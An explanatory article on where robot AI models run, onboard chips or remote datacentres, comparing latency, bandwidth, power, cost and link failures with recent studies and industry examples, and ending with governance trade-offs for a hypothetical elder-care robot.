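Network delay could make the robot arms less reliable when they used a remote computer. When a DGX Spark workstation ran π0.5 over a nearly ideal connection, the arms succeeded at the tape task 80% of the time. Pohland and colleagues then added a random delay that averaged 10 milliseconds each way, and success fell to 70%. Switching to the faster A100 raised it back to 80%, because the time saved on computing made up for the network delay. The same delay reduced success at avoiding the hidden obstacle from 100% to 80%.

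These drops are less certain than the Orin's. If each test again had 20 attempts, the difference between 80% and 70% is two dropped tapes. Thor also took 84 milliseconds longer than the A100 to produce each chunk, with no loss of success. A 20-millisecond network delay would be unlikely to matter more than those 84 milliseconds on the chip, unless its irregularity caused the harm or the Spark was already nearly too slow.

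Sending video is a more basic difficulty. The three cameras on the tape task sent about 100 megabits a second without any loss of quality. Compressing the video to 12 or 6.5 megabits a second made the arms less successful. In the worst cases, compression reduced the accuracy of both the arms and the mapping system by nearly 20%.

The mapping results suggest how a robot should use a poor connection. From full-size video at 15 frames a second, the system identified 59 kinds of object. When the researchers shrank the pictures to a quarter of their width and height, it still found 81% of them, using 1.7 megabits a second. Sending one full-size picture a second used about the same bandwidth, but the system found only 71%. For this job, frequent small pictures were better than occasional sharp ones. (The percentages measure agreement with the system's own best map, which may itself have missed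 things.)

A network also gets slower as more robots share it. Stretch sent about 50 megabits a second while it checked the door. The researchers replayed that traffic for a growing number of robots on one Wi-Fi network, and the average round trip for another device rose to nearly 25 milliseconds. The delay also varied more, with a standard deviation of up to 50 milliseconds. This would hardly matter in an office with one mug-collecting robot, but a warehouse with dozens might need a network designed for them.

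### Better software on the same chip

Either the chip or its software could explain the Orin's poor result on the tape task. In *EagleVLA*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that software makes a large difference. With standard research software, π0.5 took 1,421 milliseconds per chunk on their Orin, more than three times as long as in Pohland's study. They then rewrote the software without changing the model's calculations, which cut the time to 271 milliseconds on the same Orin and from 458 to 133 milliseconds on Thor.

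Standard software works out the sequence of operations again for every chunk, although the sequence hardly changes. Yang and colleagues recorded it once and replayed it, which accounted for much of the saving. They also kept intermediate results in the graphics processor's memory instead of copying them back and forth.

Yang and colleagues then changed how often each part of the model runs. By the time a slow chip has run π0.5's large vision-language network and then its smaller action expert, the scene has changed. They added a network of 40 million parameters, about 1% of the model's size, that predicts what the large network will output when the next movement begins and estimates how reliable that prediction is. While confidence is high, the action expert uses the prediction and the large network doesn't run. Confidence drops at moments such as grasping and placing, and the large network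 then processes the scene again. With all these changes, the Orin could update the robot's movements about ten times a second, up from 0.7.

Yang and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot folding clothes, with a different VLA called XR-1. They counted how many of ten attempts succeeded at each stage.

| Computer and software | Picking up | Folding | Putting away |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 10 | 7 | 10 |
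| Orin, ordinary software | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Orin, EagleVLA | 10 | 8 | 9 |

With better software, the 50-watt Orin did about as well as a 450-watt card. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish seven successes from eight, but enough to show that the Orin's original failure at folding was mostly a software problem.

The difference in power matters for a robot that carries its own computer. Yang and colleagues report that, on a 500-watt-hour battery, the gaming card cut battery life to a sixth of that with an Orin. This ratio, like the figure for Stretch, depends on the robot's body using little power. If both computers ran at maximum power, a sixfold difference would mean that the rest of the robot used only about 30 watts. If the body used 300 watts, the card would roughly halve the battery life.

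Another way to speed up a robot is to use a much smaller model. Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LiteVLA-Edge*, ran a VLA with 256 million parameters on an Orin at 4 bits per parameter. It took 150.5 milliseconds to turn a picture and an instruction into one movement command, and the time varied by less than a millisecond over 300 runs. They measured only speed, not whether the robot could do anything useful. The speed also isn't especially impressive, because on EagleVLA's figures an Orin can run π0.5, a model more than ten times as large, in less than twice the time and get a whole chunk of movements from it.

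Yang and colleagues show that today's action layers can run on a robot with only a small drop in success rate, but they acknowledge that their gains may not be enough as models grow. The planning layer is a harder test because it needs more general ability.

### Planning without the cloud

*LocalNav* (Baumann, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) timed 475 requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from a simulated robot that was searching homes for named objects. The answers took 10.86 seconds on average, with a median of 9.5. The model's own computation probably took up most of that time, as with GPT-6 Astra's planning calls. An onboard planner would match that speed if it answered within about ten seconds, in which time an Orin can generate roughly 400 tokens with a 4-billion-parameter model.

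The robot in this test keeps a list of the rooms and objects it has seen. At each decision, the planner uses the list and a picture to choose whether to go to an object, explore a room, look for new rooms or report that it has finished. Separate navigation software drives the robot. Gemini found the right object in 41.6% of 3,000 simulated searches, compared with 39.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 38.0% for GPT-5.4. All three are older than the best models of late 2026. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that fits on an Orin, found it in 26.0%.

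Baumann and colleagues improved the small model in two stages. First, they trained it on about 500 examples of a large model's reasoning during successful searches. Claude's examples raised its success to 35.2%, while Gemini's raised it only to 30.6%, even though Gemini was better at the task. In the second stage, the small model produced four answers at each decision, a simulator carried out all four, and training reinforced the answers that brought the robot closer to its goal. This raised success to 37.4%.

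The model was still too slow because it wrote more than 400 tokens before each decision. Baumann and colleagues rewarded brevity during the practice stage and stored the parameters at about 4 bits each. These changes cut computing time on an Orin from 214 seconds per search to 42, or about seven seconds per decision. Gemini, running in the cloud, took slightly longer, at about 52 seconds per search by the same measurements. The final onboard model succeeded in 34.5% of searches, about five-sixths of Gemini's success rate.

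One limit of this result is that the simulator supplied the identity of each object, so the test didn't include recognising them. Baumann and colleagues also tried the system in a real flat and on a four-legged robot, where it found a piano and a person sitting at a table, but they didn't measure a success rate in those trials.

The training matters more for the question of AGI. Gemini could do the search without special training, and it could also explain a tenancy agreement. The small model caught up at that one task after training on it, which is how engineers make a good narrow system. The experiment doesn't show whether a 4-billion-parameter model could catch up at every task at once.

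A planner can also save time by reasoning less often. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On-Device Robotic Planning*, noticed that a robot's next decision is usually the same as its last, so a robot crossing an office, for example, doesn't need to reconsider its plan at every step. They ran a 4-billion-parameter planner on a 16-gigabyte Jetson, where one full round of reasoning took about 44 seconds, and added two quicker checks to determine when a full round was needed.

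One check compares the new camera image with the previous one, using parts of the vision network that respond to real changes in the scene. If something has changed, the second check has the model answer a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the current action can continue. Lee and colleagues ran ten examples with and without full reasoning and calculated the average difference in the model's internal state. When they added that difference to the state, the model behaved somewhat as though it had already reasoned. This raised the accuracy of the quick decisions from 76% to 91%, and each took about 0.4 seconds.

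In real-world navigation tests, the robot's speed rose from 0.28 to 7.66 centimetres a second, while its success rate fell from 68% to 64%. Crossing ten metres would take about an hour at the original speed and a little over two minutes at the new one. On a table-top task with a robot arm, the speed more than doubled and the success rate fell from 76% to 73%. These success rates exclude mechanical failures such as a slipping gripper.

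The shortcuts worked well, but the planner was weak. It completed fewer than 10% of its tasks in simulated homes that it hadn't seen in training, even when it reasoned in full, so Lee and colleagues used familiar homes for their main simulated comparison. Their method makes a small planner faster but not more general.

### Dividing the work between robot and cloud

If a large model plans better and a nearby one responds faster, a robot might use both. Engineers have tried several ways of dividing the work, which differ in how much the robot can still do when the connection fails.

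*RoboECC* (2026) describes a system that splits one VLA between the cloud, which runs the larger part, and a device on or near the robot, which runs a lighter part. The system moves the split point as network conditions change. This makes sense when the onboard computer is weak, since VLAs without special optimisation produce only one to three actions a second on such devices. But neither part can work alone, so if the link fails, the robot's part no longer receives the intermediate results it needs to choose a movement.

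*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot control system designed to keep working when replies from the cloud arrive late. A 7-billion-parameter model in the cloud analyzes the scene and sends back a set of numbers that describe the task. A small network near the robot combines the latest numbers it has received with a fresh camera image to choose the movement. It never waits for newer numbers, even if the latest are a second old, and relies on the fresh image to correct for anything that has moved.

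The small network has to learn how far to trust old information. During training, the cloud model sees two pictures from the same recording, one current and one from up to 20 steps earlier. The system predicts a movement from each, and both predictions have to match what the human demonstrator did at the current moment. If *a* is the demonstrated movement, the training error is:

error = (1 − λ) × |prediction from the current picture − a| + λ × |prediction from the old picture − a|

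The weight λ starts at zero and rises during training, so the system learns the task before it has to handle delay. A mug's exact position in an old picture doesn't reliably show where the hand should go now, but it is still useful to know that the robot should pick up the mug. The cloud model therefore tends to send information about the task, and the small network learns to find the mug.

Peng and colleagues tested the system on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. With no delay, it succeeded in 92–98% of attempts, depending on the group of tasks. With random delays of up to 40 steps, twice the longest delay used in training, it succeeded in 64–78%. An earlier method, which predicts the robot's future position but not changes in the scene, succeeded in at most 6%.

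They also had a real robot arm try to put a toy bear in a box ten times under each condition. In half the tests, someone moved the target while the arm was reaching.

| Added round-trip delay | Target stays still | Target moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| 400 milliseconds | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 milliseconds | 80% | 70% |

A delay of 400 milliseconds is many times longer than the one that seemed to hurt π0.5 in Pohland's tests. So whether the common rule that only planning can tolerate network delay holds depends on how engineers have trained the action layer. However, the "small" half of the system in this test ran on a powerful workstation with an RTX 5080, a desktop gaming card, and nobody has shown the same result with a computer that a robot would carry.

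If the connection is lost for longer, the numbers from the cloud eventually describe a task that the robot has finished or a scene that has changed. Peng and colleagues say a real robot would still need a local fallback for this. Chiam and colleagues recommend similar precautions for any robot that depends on a remote computer, including a timer that detects when messages stop and an age limit beyond which the robot ignores instructions. These measures help the robot stop safely, but they don't let it finish collecting the mugs.

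*VLA Handover* (2026) describes a setup that leaves the robot more capable on its own. A small but complete VLA runs onboard, and a larger model on a server takes over when a detector predicts that the small one is about to fail. On three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, this closed most of the gap in success rate between the two models, with a quarter to a half as many server requests as full remote control. If the connection failed, the robot would still have the small model.

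The method fell short on the fourth group, longer tasks that the small model rarely completes by itself. Asking the server for help works well when the robot needs it only occasionally. But people want general intelligence for unfamiliar jobs, and a robot that met those all day would need the server most of the time.

### One chip for seven robots

In September 2026, Chiam and colleagues found that a single remote B300 datacentre chip could serve at most seven robots running DreamZero. Each answer gives a robot its next 1.6 seconds of movement, so the robot has to stop if the following answer takes longer than that to arrive. With seven robots, 99% of answers arrived within 1.16 seconds, and no robot had to stop.

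The robots took turns because generating video for one of them already kept the chip's arithmetic units busy. A VLA such as π0.5 uses less of a datacentre chip's capacity, so the chip can process several requests together. Pohland and colleagues found that an A100 could process four π0.5 requests at once in 158 milliseconds, about 10% longer than Thor takes for one.

Chiam and colleagues assumed a network round trip of 10 milliseconds, which requires the chip to be on the same site as the robots. A distant datacentre would lengthen the round trip, although 1.16 seconds leaves some time to spare. The quality of the movements is a more serious concern. To gain speed, they had DreamZero generate each video in a single step instead of refining it over several. NVIDIA has a version of the model retrained to work this way, but Chiam and colleagues used the ordinary one and didn't check whether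 its movements were still good.

The result also suggests that an onboard chip twice as powerful as Thor might run DreamZero fast enough for one robot, provided that single-step videos are good enough. To serve seven robots that each need an answer every 1.6 seconds, the B300 can take at most 0.23 seconds per answer. Chiam and colleagues put Thor at about a fourteenth of a B300's computing power, so Thor might take around 3.2 seconds, twice the time available. Pohland and colleagues measured 19.3 seconds, but with less optimised software.

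Chiam and colleagues estimate that a shared chip must serve more than about seven robots to save advanced silicon compared with individual onboard chips, and more than about five to save memory. A chip running DreamZero for seven robots therefore saves little or no advanced silicon and perhaps 30% of the memory. Sharing also moves the power demand from the robots' batteries to the building's supply, but doesn't reduce it. A Blackwell chip such as the B300 draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, or 170 to 200 watts per robot, while Thor draws at most 130 watts.

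The purchase price may not favour sharing either. Chiam and colleagues compare a server of eight B300s with the 56 Thors it would replace. NVIDIA launched Thor at $2,999 per module for bulk orders, so 56 would cost about $168,000. A server with eight chips of this class costs several hundred thousand dollars, but it can run a model that is too slow on Thor. The server would also cost less per robot if the robots weren't all busy at once. If each needed the model only a third of the time, one B300 could serve about 20 of them, though some would occasionally have to wait.

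Different workloads can also slow each other down when they share a chip. When Pohland and colleagues ran π0.5 and the mapping system on one A100, π0.5's response time rose by 75% to 230%. Reserving 90% of the chip for π0.5 reduced the increase to 3%, but each mapping step then took more than three times as long. A company that promises every robot quick responses has to keep some capacity idle, which raises the cost per robot.

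### From these models to an AGI

None of these experiments ran a system of human-level generality, onboard or in the cloud. DreamZero, the largest model with a published size, had 14 billion parameters, and the onboard planners had 4 billion. In the search test, even the best cloud model found the object less than half the time. The experiments compare onboard and remote computing for limited systems, so they can't show how much computing a general system would need.

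Some of the findings should still apply to a more capable robot. If a planner spends ten seconds thinking, moving it onto the robot barely shortens the total delay, so the reasons to move it are privacy and the ability to work without a connection. The action layer may not have to grow much as the planner improves, so the evidence that it can run onboard will probably still apply. The results for small planners are a weaker guide, because researchers tested each one on a narrow set of tasks.

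A better experiment is already possible, because a sturdy robot could carry a desktop computer running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Researchers could give the robot a few hundred errands it wasn't trained for, first with that model onboard, then with the strongest model in a datacentre, and then with the connection to the datacentre cut halfway through. The difference in completed errands between the first two conditions would measure how much general ability a robot gives up by running its planner onboard.

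## Where working robots do their thinking

Researchers at Apple carried out part of that experiment in November 2026, when they put a desktop computer on the back of a walking robot, which then planned and moved without a network connection. Other companies run their robots' models in datacentres. Several robot fleets in shops and on roads also depend on people in an office, who step in when the software gets stuck.

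### A desktop computer on a robot's back

In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*, Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues (2026) ran all three layers of their system, HALO, on a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot. The robot carried a Mac mini with 64 gigabytes of memory in a case on its back and supplied the computer's power. With all its extra equipment, the robot weighed under 38 kilograms.

The planner was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, stored at 4 bits each. Every second or two, it processed the latest camera image and chose whether to move on, retry, change the plan or ask a person. A second network, built around a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model, turned the current step into a five-second plan for whole-body movement, which it revised three times a second. The G1's own small NVIDIA chip, a Jetson Orin NX,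 updated the joint targets 50 times a second. It also used a depth camera to adjust the movement if a chair wasn't quite where the movement plan had placed it.

The planner and the movement network shared the Mac's graphics processor. Movement took priority, because a robot can't pause in mid-stride, but the planner kept at least 60% of the processor's time. Sharing barely slowed the movement network, from 152 milliseconds to 155, but it roughly doubled the planner's decision time, from 0.72 seconds to 1.46. A planner with ten times as many active parameters might need ten seconds or more.

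A Mac mini of this kind weighs about 0.7 kilograms and draws at most 140 watts. The G1 normally runs for about two hours on a battery of roughly 420 watt-hours, so powering a Mac at full load from the same battery would cut the running time to about 70 minutes. Thor has the same memory bandwidth as the Mac, so a robot with a Thor could probably run this planner at a similar speed.

HALO succeeded in 91% of 360 trials of single tasks, in six places it hadn't seen in training. The tasks included sitting on a chair, crawling under a table and stepping sideways through a half-open door. Sequences of tasks were harder. In ten trials of each, the robot always went through a door and walked to an object, but it succeeded only six times at crouching under a table and then sitting down. It succeeded five times at crouching under a table, walking to a box and pushing it. In three of the five failures,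 it came out from under the table with its head turned away from the box and never found it.

A more capable planner might not have helped, because HALO's planner can choose from only 11 subtasks, and none of them is looking around. A person has to add each new physical skill by writing its instructions and setting the robot's key poses. The language model on the robot's back could probably draft a letter, but the robot has no subtask for opening the dishwasher door.

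Hu and colleagues can also connect HALO to a stronger model in the cloud, which they say may plan better, but they don't compare the two. Their results show that a small humanoid can carry a fairly general language model and plan with it, but not how well that model would plan if the robot could do a thousand different things.

### Smaller models on the robot

Figure also runs everything on the robot, according to Chiam and colleagues. When the company introduced Helix in 2025, it said the planner had 7 billion parameters, the movement network had 80 million, and both ran on two low-power graphics chips. At 4 bits per parameter, the whole system would take up less than 4 gigabytes. In one demonstration, two robots put away groceries they hadn't handled before. In early 2026 a newer version, Helix 02, unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a continuous four-minute run. Figure's evidence was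 a video of that one successful run, which doesn't show how many others failed.

Figure's best-documented factory job was much narrower. For 11 months, its robots loaded sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Figure counted more than 90,000 parts and 1,250 hours of operation. This is good evidence that the robots are durable, but little evidence of how they would do in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they loaded the same few parts each time.

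Google DeepMind has built both kinds of system. Its Gemini Robotics model of March 2025 ran a large network in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot that turned the network's output into movements. Google cut the cloud network's response time to under 160 milliseconds, and the full cycle from camera image to movement took about 250 milliseconds. In June 2025 it released Gemini Robotics On-Device, which needs no connection to the cloud. The model could fold clothes and unzip bags with a pair of robot arms, and developers could teach it a new task with 50 to 100 demonstrations.

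Google still recommended the cloud version to anyone who didn't need to work offline, because it did better in Google's own tests. This is a rare case of one company offering similar models to run in the cloud and on the robot. The comparison doesn't show how much ability a robot gives up by running its own model, because Google didn't publish the models' sizes and the difference in ability may come partly from training.

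NVIDIA has demonstrated GR00T N1.6, a VLA with about 3 billion parameters, running on a Jetson Thor computer and controlling a two-armed robot from the German company Franka. Arms like these usually stand on a bench and plug into the wall, so calling their computer "onboard" means little more than that it is in the same room. A mobile robot could carry the same chip, though.

Some of the evidence on NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Edge comes from a bench test. *FlashRT-PAI* (2026) describes timing a version of the model on Thor, along with π0.5 and a newer GR00T model, using fixed or recorded inputs. No robot moved during the tests, so they can show whether a chip produces movements fast enough, but not whether the movements work. The researchers also timed two other world action models, but only on an RTX 5090 gaming card.

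A company's size isn't a reliable guide to where its models run. Chiam and colleagues expect smaller companies, such as Dyna and Sunday, to start with models that fit on a Jetson or a gaming graphics card, because their first robots will do narrow jobs in controlled places. They expect the biggest developers, such as NVIDIA and Google, to run heavy reasoning in the cloud and keep only a small model on the robot, but Google and NVIDIA have both released models for the robot's own chip.

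### Models that stay in the datacentre

π0.7 runs outside the robot. Ai and colleagues used one NVIDIA H100, a datacentre chip, for its movement model, which took 38 milliseconds in its simplest form. With a memory of earlier camera frames and pictures of the goal, it took up to 127. The separate model that draws those pictures needed four more H100s and took 1.25 seconds for each set. The robot asked for a new set every four seconds and kept moving while it waited.

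Five H100s can draw 3.5 kilowatts, more than ten times what a humanoid's body uses in normal motion. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a robot that sends this work elsewhere needs only 20 to 30 watts for camera processing and its wireless link.

The movement model probably doesn't need a datacentre, since Thor can run the somewhat smaller π0.5 about as fast with Yang and colleagues' software. But a robot would struggle to run the picture model onboard as it is now built. Four H100s can do about 8,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about 15 times as many as Thor, so Thor might take 19 seconds to draw pictures that the robot needs every four seconds. Physical Intelligence could leave the pictures out, draw them less often or find a way to make them with less computation.

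Companies may also choose the cloud for reasons unrelated to what a robot's own computer can run. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service for other robot companies in October. A customer uploads recordings from its own robots, adapts a model on Physical Intelligence's computers, and then has its robots send requests to a hosted gateway. The customer doesn't have to build its own training system. Physical Intelligence can replace the underlying model whenever it has a better one, and can keep the weights of its newest models private.

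Telexistence, a Japanese company with more than 300 robots in convenience stores, tried a larger model than the ones its robots use. *Bringing a Frontier World Model to the Convenience Store*, published by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes how the two companies adapted the model, DreamZero, to a Telexistence robot. DreamZero had to run in the cloud. Each step took 583 milliseconds on an Amazon server with NVIDIA B200 chips, about eight times faster than on one with workstation cards. AWS calls that close to the speed needed for real-time control.

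The post's experiments were much more limited than its opening example of a robot serving customers in Tokyo, which gives the impression that DreamZero is already doing this. In simulation, the best version of the model picked up blocks of the right colour 45% of the time. A version trained on recordings from the real robot scored zero in the simulator, largely because the simulated robot's joints and movements didn't match the real one's. For the cashier task, the engineers checked only how closely the model's predicted movements matched recorded ones.

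Telexistence wanted to know whether DreamZero would outperform the VLAs its robots already use. The post gives no success rate for those VLAs on the same tasks, so its figures don't show whether DreamZero is better. Telexistence's commercial robots still run on VLAs, the older kind of model.

### Amazon's 62-billion-parameter model

Amazon's robotics laboratory introduced FAR-1, a larger model than any of these, in December 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) gives its size as 62 billion parameters. About 1 billion encode images, another billion decode them, and the remaining 60 billion form a core that uses only some of its experts at each step.

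FAR-1 works with text, pictures, depth maps and outlines of objects, and can generate images of what a scene will look like next. In Amazon's own tests it scored 58.1 at finding and outlining named objects, against 54.1 for SAM 3, a specialised model from Meta. Amazon intends it as a base for systems that move around and handle things. It is strongest at understanding a scene, which a robot needs to do for both planning and movement.

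Amazon's figures for speed give a clue to the hardware. The model can produce a 34-token answer from a new camera image in under 200 milliseconds, which means at least 170 tokens a second. Thor could easily hold a model of this size at 4 bits per parameter. But to produce one token at a time at that speed, it could read no more than this for each token:

273 gigabytes a second ÷ 170 tokens a second ≈ 1.6 gigabytes

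That is about 3.2 billion parameters at 4 bits, even if processing the image took no time. An NVIDIA B200 in a datacentre can read 8,000 gigabytes a second, so it could easily reach the published speed even if it read all of FAR-1 for every token. Thor could reach that speed only if FAR-1 used very few of its parameters at a time or produced several tokens in one pass. It is unclear where the model runs in Amazon's warehouses.

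Amazon says about 500 production robots are involved, and it plans a tenfold expansion for 2027. That is still a small part of its fleet, which passed a million robots in 2025, most of which carry shelves and packages. The count also doesn't show how much of FAR-1 each robot depends on or how often a person has to help.

Plans like this can change quickly. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) announced Blue Jay, an Amazon system that coordinated several robot arms to handle packages. Four months later, Amazon added a note to the page saying it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep using the underlying technology.

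### People on call

Some robots rely on a person for their most general thinking. In 2025 the news site Rest of World reported that workers in Manila were each monitoring about 50 Telexistence robots as they restocked drinks in Japanese shops. The robots needed help about 4% of the time, for instance after dropping a can, and a worker then put on a virtual-reality headset and steered the arm. The 4% more likely refers to individual attempts than to working hours, because 4% of working hours would mean that each worker had, on average, about two robots in trouble at any moment.

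A self-driving taxi's onboard computer does the driving, and a remote worker helps by answering questions such as whether the car can pass a parked lorry. In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then the head of the taxi company Cruise, said that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. Cruise said that a session began every four to five miles and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

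These rates show that, on average, the cars need help rarely enough for one person to cover many of them. They don't measure how intelligent the cars are, because a company can lower its rate by avoiding difficult streets or letting a car wait longer before it requests help, as well as by improving the software.

Home robots may need much more help, at least at first. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid. If NEO can't do a chore, the owner can book a session in which an employee steers it remotely, and the company uses the recordings to train its model. Remote control can also make a demonstration misleading. At a Tesla event in October 2024, people helped operate the Optimus robots that served drinks and chatted with guests, and not everyone who saw them realized this.

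### When the link fails

A robot that depends on a distant computer or person has to do something when no answer arrives. Short gaps are common. Chiam and colleagues note that a robot may briefly lose its connection when it switches between Wi-Fi access points or from Wi-Fi to a mobile network. Longer failures make it clearer which abilities run on the robot itself.

Cruise had such a failure in August 2023, when about ten of its cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked traffic. The company said a music festival across the city had overloaded the mobile network, which delayed its contact with the cars. The cars could still detect obstacles and stop, but they couldn't get the advice they needed to move out of the way.

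In December 2025, a power cut affected about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, and said they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a queue built up, and some cars stood in the road while they waited. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

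The driving software didn't fail in either case. Waymo's cars could cross the junctions using their onboard systems, and most of the time they did. Human attention ran short because one event made many cars send staff the same query at once. A staffing level that works on an average day can be far too low when requests arrive together, and a datacentre that serves many robots could have the same problem.

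Radio jamming in the war in Ukraine has tested drones more harshly. An ordinary camera drone that loses its pilot's signal usually keeps itself level and uses satellite navigation to fly home. If jamming blocks the satellite signal too, the drone can still stay level but can't navigate home, so it may drift or land where it is. In 2023 RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and named electronic warfare as a major cause.

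Small attack drones are even more dependent, because the pilot steers by live video. When the picture disappears, often in the last few hundred metres, the drone usually misses. Manufacturers have responded by adding a small onboard computer that can follow a target after the pilot has selected it over the radio link, so the drone can finish the approach without the link. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%, though those figures come from a war in which both sides have reasons to exaggerate. Other drones trail an optical fibre many kilometres long, so the pilot can keep control despite radio jamming.

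Planetary rovers always have a poor link to their operators. A signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so nobody can steer a rover there in real time. NASA's Perseverance rover photographs the ground, finds the rocks and chooses a path round them by itself. In its first Martian year it drove 88% of its 17.7 kilometres this way, and it once covered almost 700 metres without a person reviewing the route. Its main computer runs at 200 megahertz and has 256 megabytes of memory, far less than a cheap phone.

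People on Earth still decide where the rover should go and what it should study. For two drives in December 2025, engineers had Anthropic's Claude, running in a datacentre on Earth, plan the broad route from pictures taken in orbit. They checked the plan and sent it to Mars. The rover drove 210 metres on one day and 246 on the other, using its own old processor to avoid rocks.

About every two years the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio signals. When this happened in October 2021, NASA stopped sending commands for about two weeks. Perseverance and an older rover, Curiosity, kept measuring the weather and watching for dust devils, but NASA didn't let either of them drive. Perseverance could have avoided rocks by itself, but nobody would have been able to deal with a surprise.

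A robot can also lose its link to the cloud permanently. Moxie, an $800 companion robot for children, relied on a cloud-based language model for conversation. When its maker, Embodied, ran out of money in December 2024, it told owners that the robot would soon stop working. The motors, cameras and speakers still worked. Embodied later released software that let owners with technical skills run a replacement server at home.

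### Narrow work onboard and broad planning elsewhere

These systems only partly fit the pattern Chiam and colleagues describe, in which narrow robots run their whole model on board and general robots do their planning in a datacentre.

| System | Work | Where planning happens | Where movement is worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | Walking, sitting, crawling and pushing | On the robot | On the robot |
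| Helix | Household demonstrations | On the robot | On the robot |
| Gemini Robotics, cloud version | Many tasks with two arms | In the cloud | Mostly in the cloud |
| π0.7 | Many household tasks | Off the robot | Off the robot |
| Waymo's cars | Driving in selected cities | In the car, with advice from people | In the car |
| Perseverance | Exploring Mars | Mostly on Earth | On the rover |

Perseverance is the clearest example in favour. Its onboard software does one difficult job well, and people and computers on Earth handle everything that needs wider knowledge. Waymo's cars do more of their own planning, but they also turn to a person in unusual situations.

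HALO and Helix are counter-examples, because both robots carry a planner that understands ordinary language. HALO's planner is the broadest part of its system, and the robot is narrow because its list of movements is short. Neither case is decisive against the argument, though, because choosing from 11 subtasks takes much less reasoning than running an errand in an unfamiliar office, and a robot with more to choose from might need a larger planner.

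π0.7 departs from the pattern in the other direction, because its movement model runs off the robot too. The workers in Manila do something similar when they steer a robot's arm from another country, since the robot usually knows that the can belongs on the shelf and needs help with picking it up.

Safety, convenience and commercial interest often explain a company's choice of where to run its models better than the breadth of the robots' work does. A driverless taxi has to be able to stop safely when the network fails, so it carries a powerful computer, which its large battery can run. A research laboratory can put its robots next to a rack of H100s and shrink the model later. A company that sells access to its models has a commercial reason to keep them on its own servers, even if its customers' robots could run them.

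All of these machines, though, run their fastest control on board. π0.7's robots have servo loops in their joints, a jammed drone can still keep itself level, and Cruise's cars could brake on their own. HALO has to balance on two legs, so its movement controller, which runs 50 times a second, stays on the robot even when the planner is in the cloud. If the cloud connection failed, HALO could switch to the 35-billion-parameter planner on its back.

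## What would follow if AGI could, or could not, run in one machine

So far, where a robot does its planning matters mainly to its engineers. If the planner were an AGI, its location would also matter to governments and to the people who lived with the robot. Nobody has an AGI to test, so the arguments are all conditional, and some of their steps are much stronger than others.

### A robot carer in two worlds

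Margaret is 84 and lives alone. A robot carer helps her wash, brings her tablets at eight and calls for help if she falls. In one scenario, the robot's AGI runs on a computer inside its body. In the other, the AGI runs in a datacentre, and only the fast control of movement stays on the robot. The robot is equally capable in both scenarios.

Suppose the robot has been crushing a slow-release tablet that Margaret should swallow whole. If the AGI runs in the datacentre, the maker can correct the mistake in every home overnight. The maker can also raise the price or end the service, and Margaret has no way to keep the old version. If the AGI runs onboard, her family can refuse an update they dislike, but they might also refuse the update that stops the robot crushing the tablets.

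Onboard computing makes this independence possible but doesn't guarantee it. A maker could still lock the computer, upload recordings and disable any robot that missed a daily check-in. So a robot with a remote AGI almost certainly depends on whoever runs the datacentre, but it is much less certain that an owner would control a robot with an onboard AGI.

A datacentre would be easier for a safety inspector to check, because one visit could cover the model and the records from every home. Checking robots that run the model onboard would take thousands of visits or thousands of cooperative owners. Owners could also retrain their robots. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which assesses 20 ways to govern AI while it runs, finds that further training can remove safeguards inside a model, but controls on the provider's own platform can survive it. A robot that never connects to a platform would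 have only its internal safeguards.

The best safety argument for running the AGI in a datacentre is that the maker could stop every robot within seconds. A robot lifting Margaret out of the bath would still need enough onboard software to put her down first. Stopping an onboard AGI would require somebody nearby to press a switch, and Margaret may be on the floor, unable to reach it. The maker could add a remote stop signal, but it would work only while the robot was connected, and an intruder who obtained it could stop every robot carer at once.

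The robot also sees Margaret undressed and can tell when the house is empty. A remote AGI needs some of those images, and the company's staff may be able to look at them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 blog post, recounts what OpenAI disclosed after a mass shooting in Canada that February. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account months earlier, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, so they could evidently read the conversations. An onboard AGI could process the robot's images without sending them outside the house.

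Neither arrangement is clearly cheaper. According to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, eight connected A100 datacentre chips rented for less than $10 an hour in 2023, or up to $88,000 a year. A $10,000 desktop computer that lasted five years would cost about $2,200 a year, including electricity. Renting would be cheaper only if about 40 or more robots could share the eight chips, which is plausible if each robot needs its planner for a few seconds at a time.

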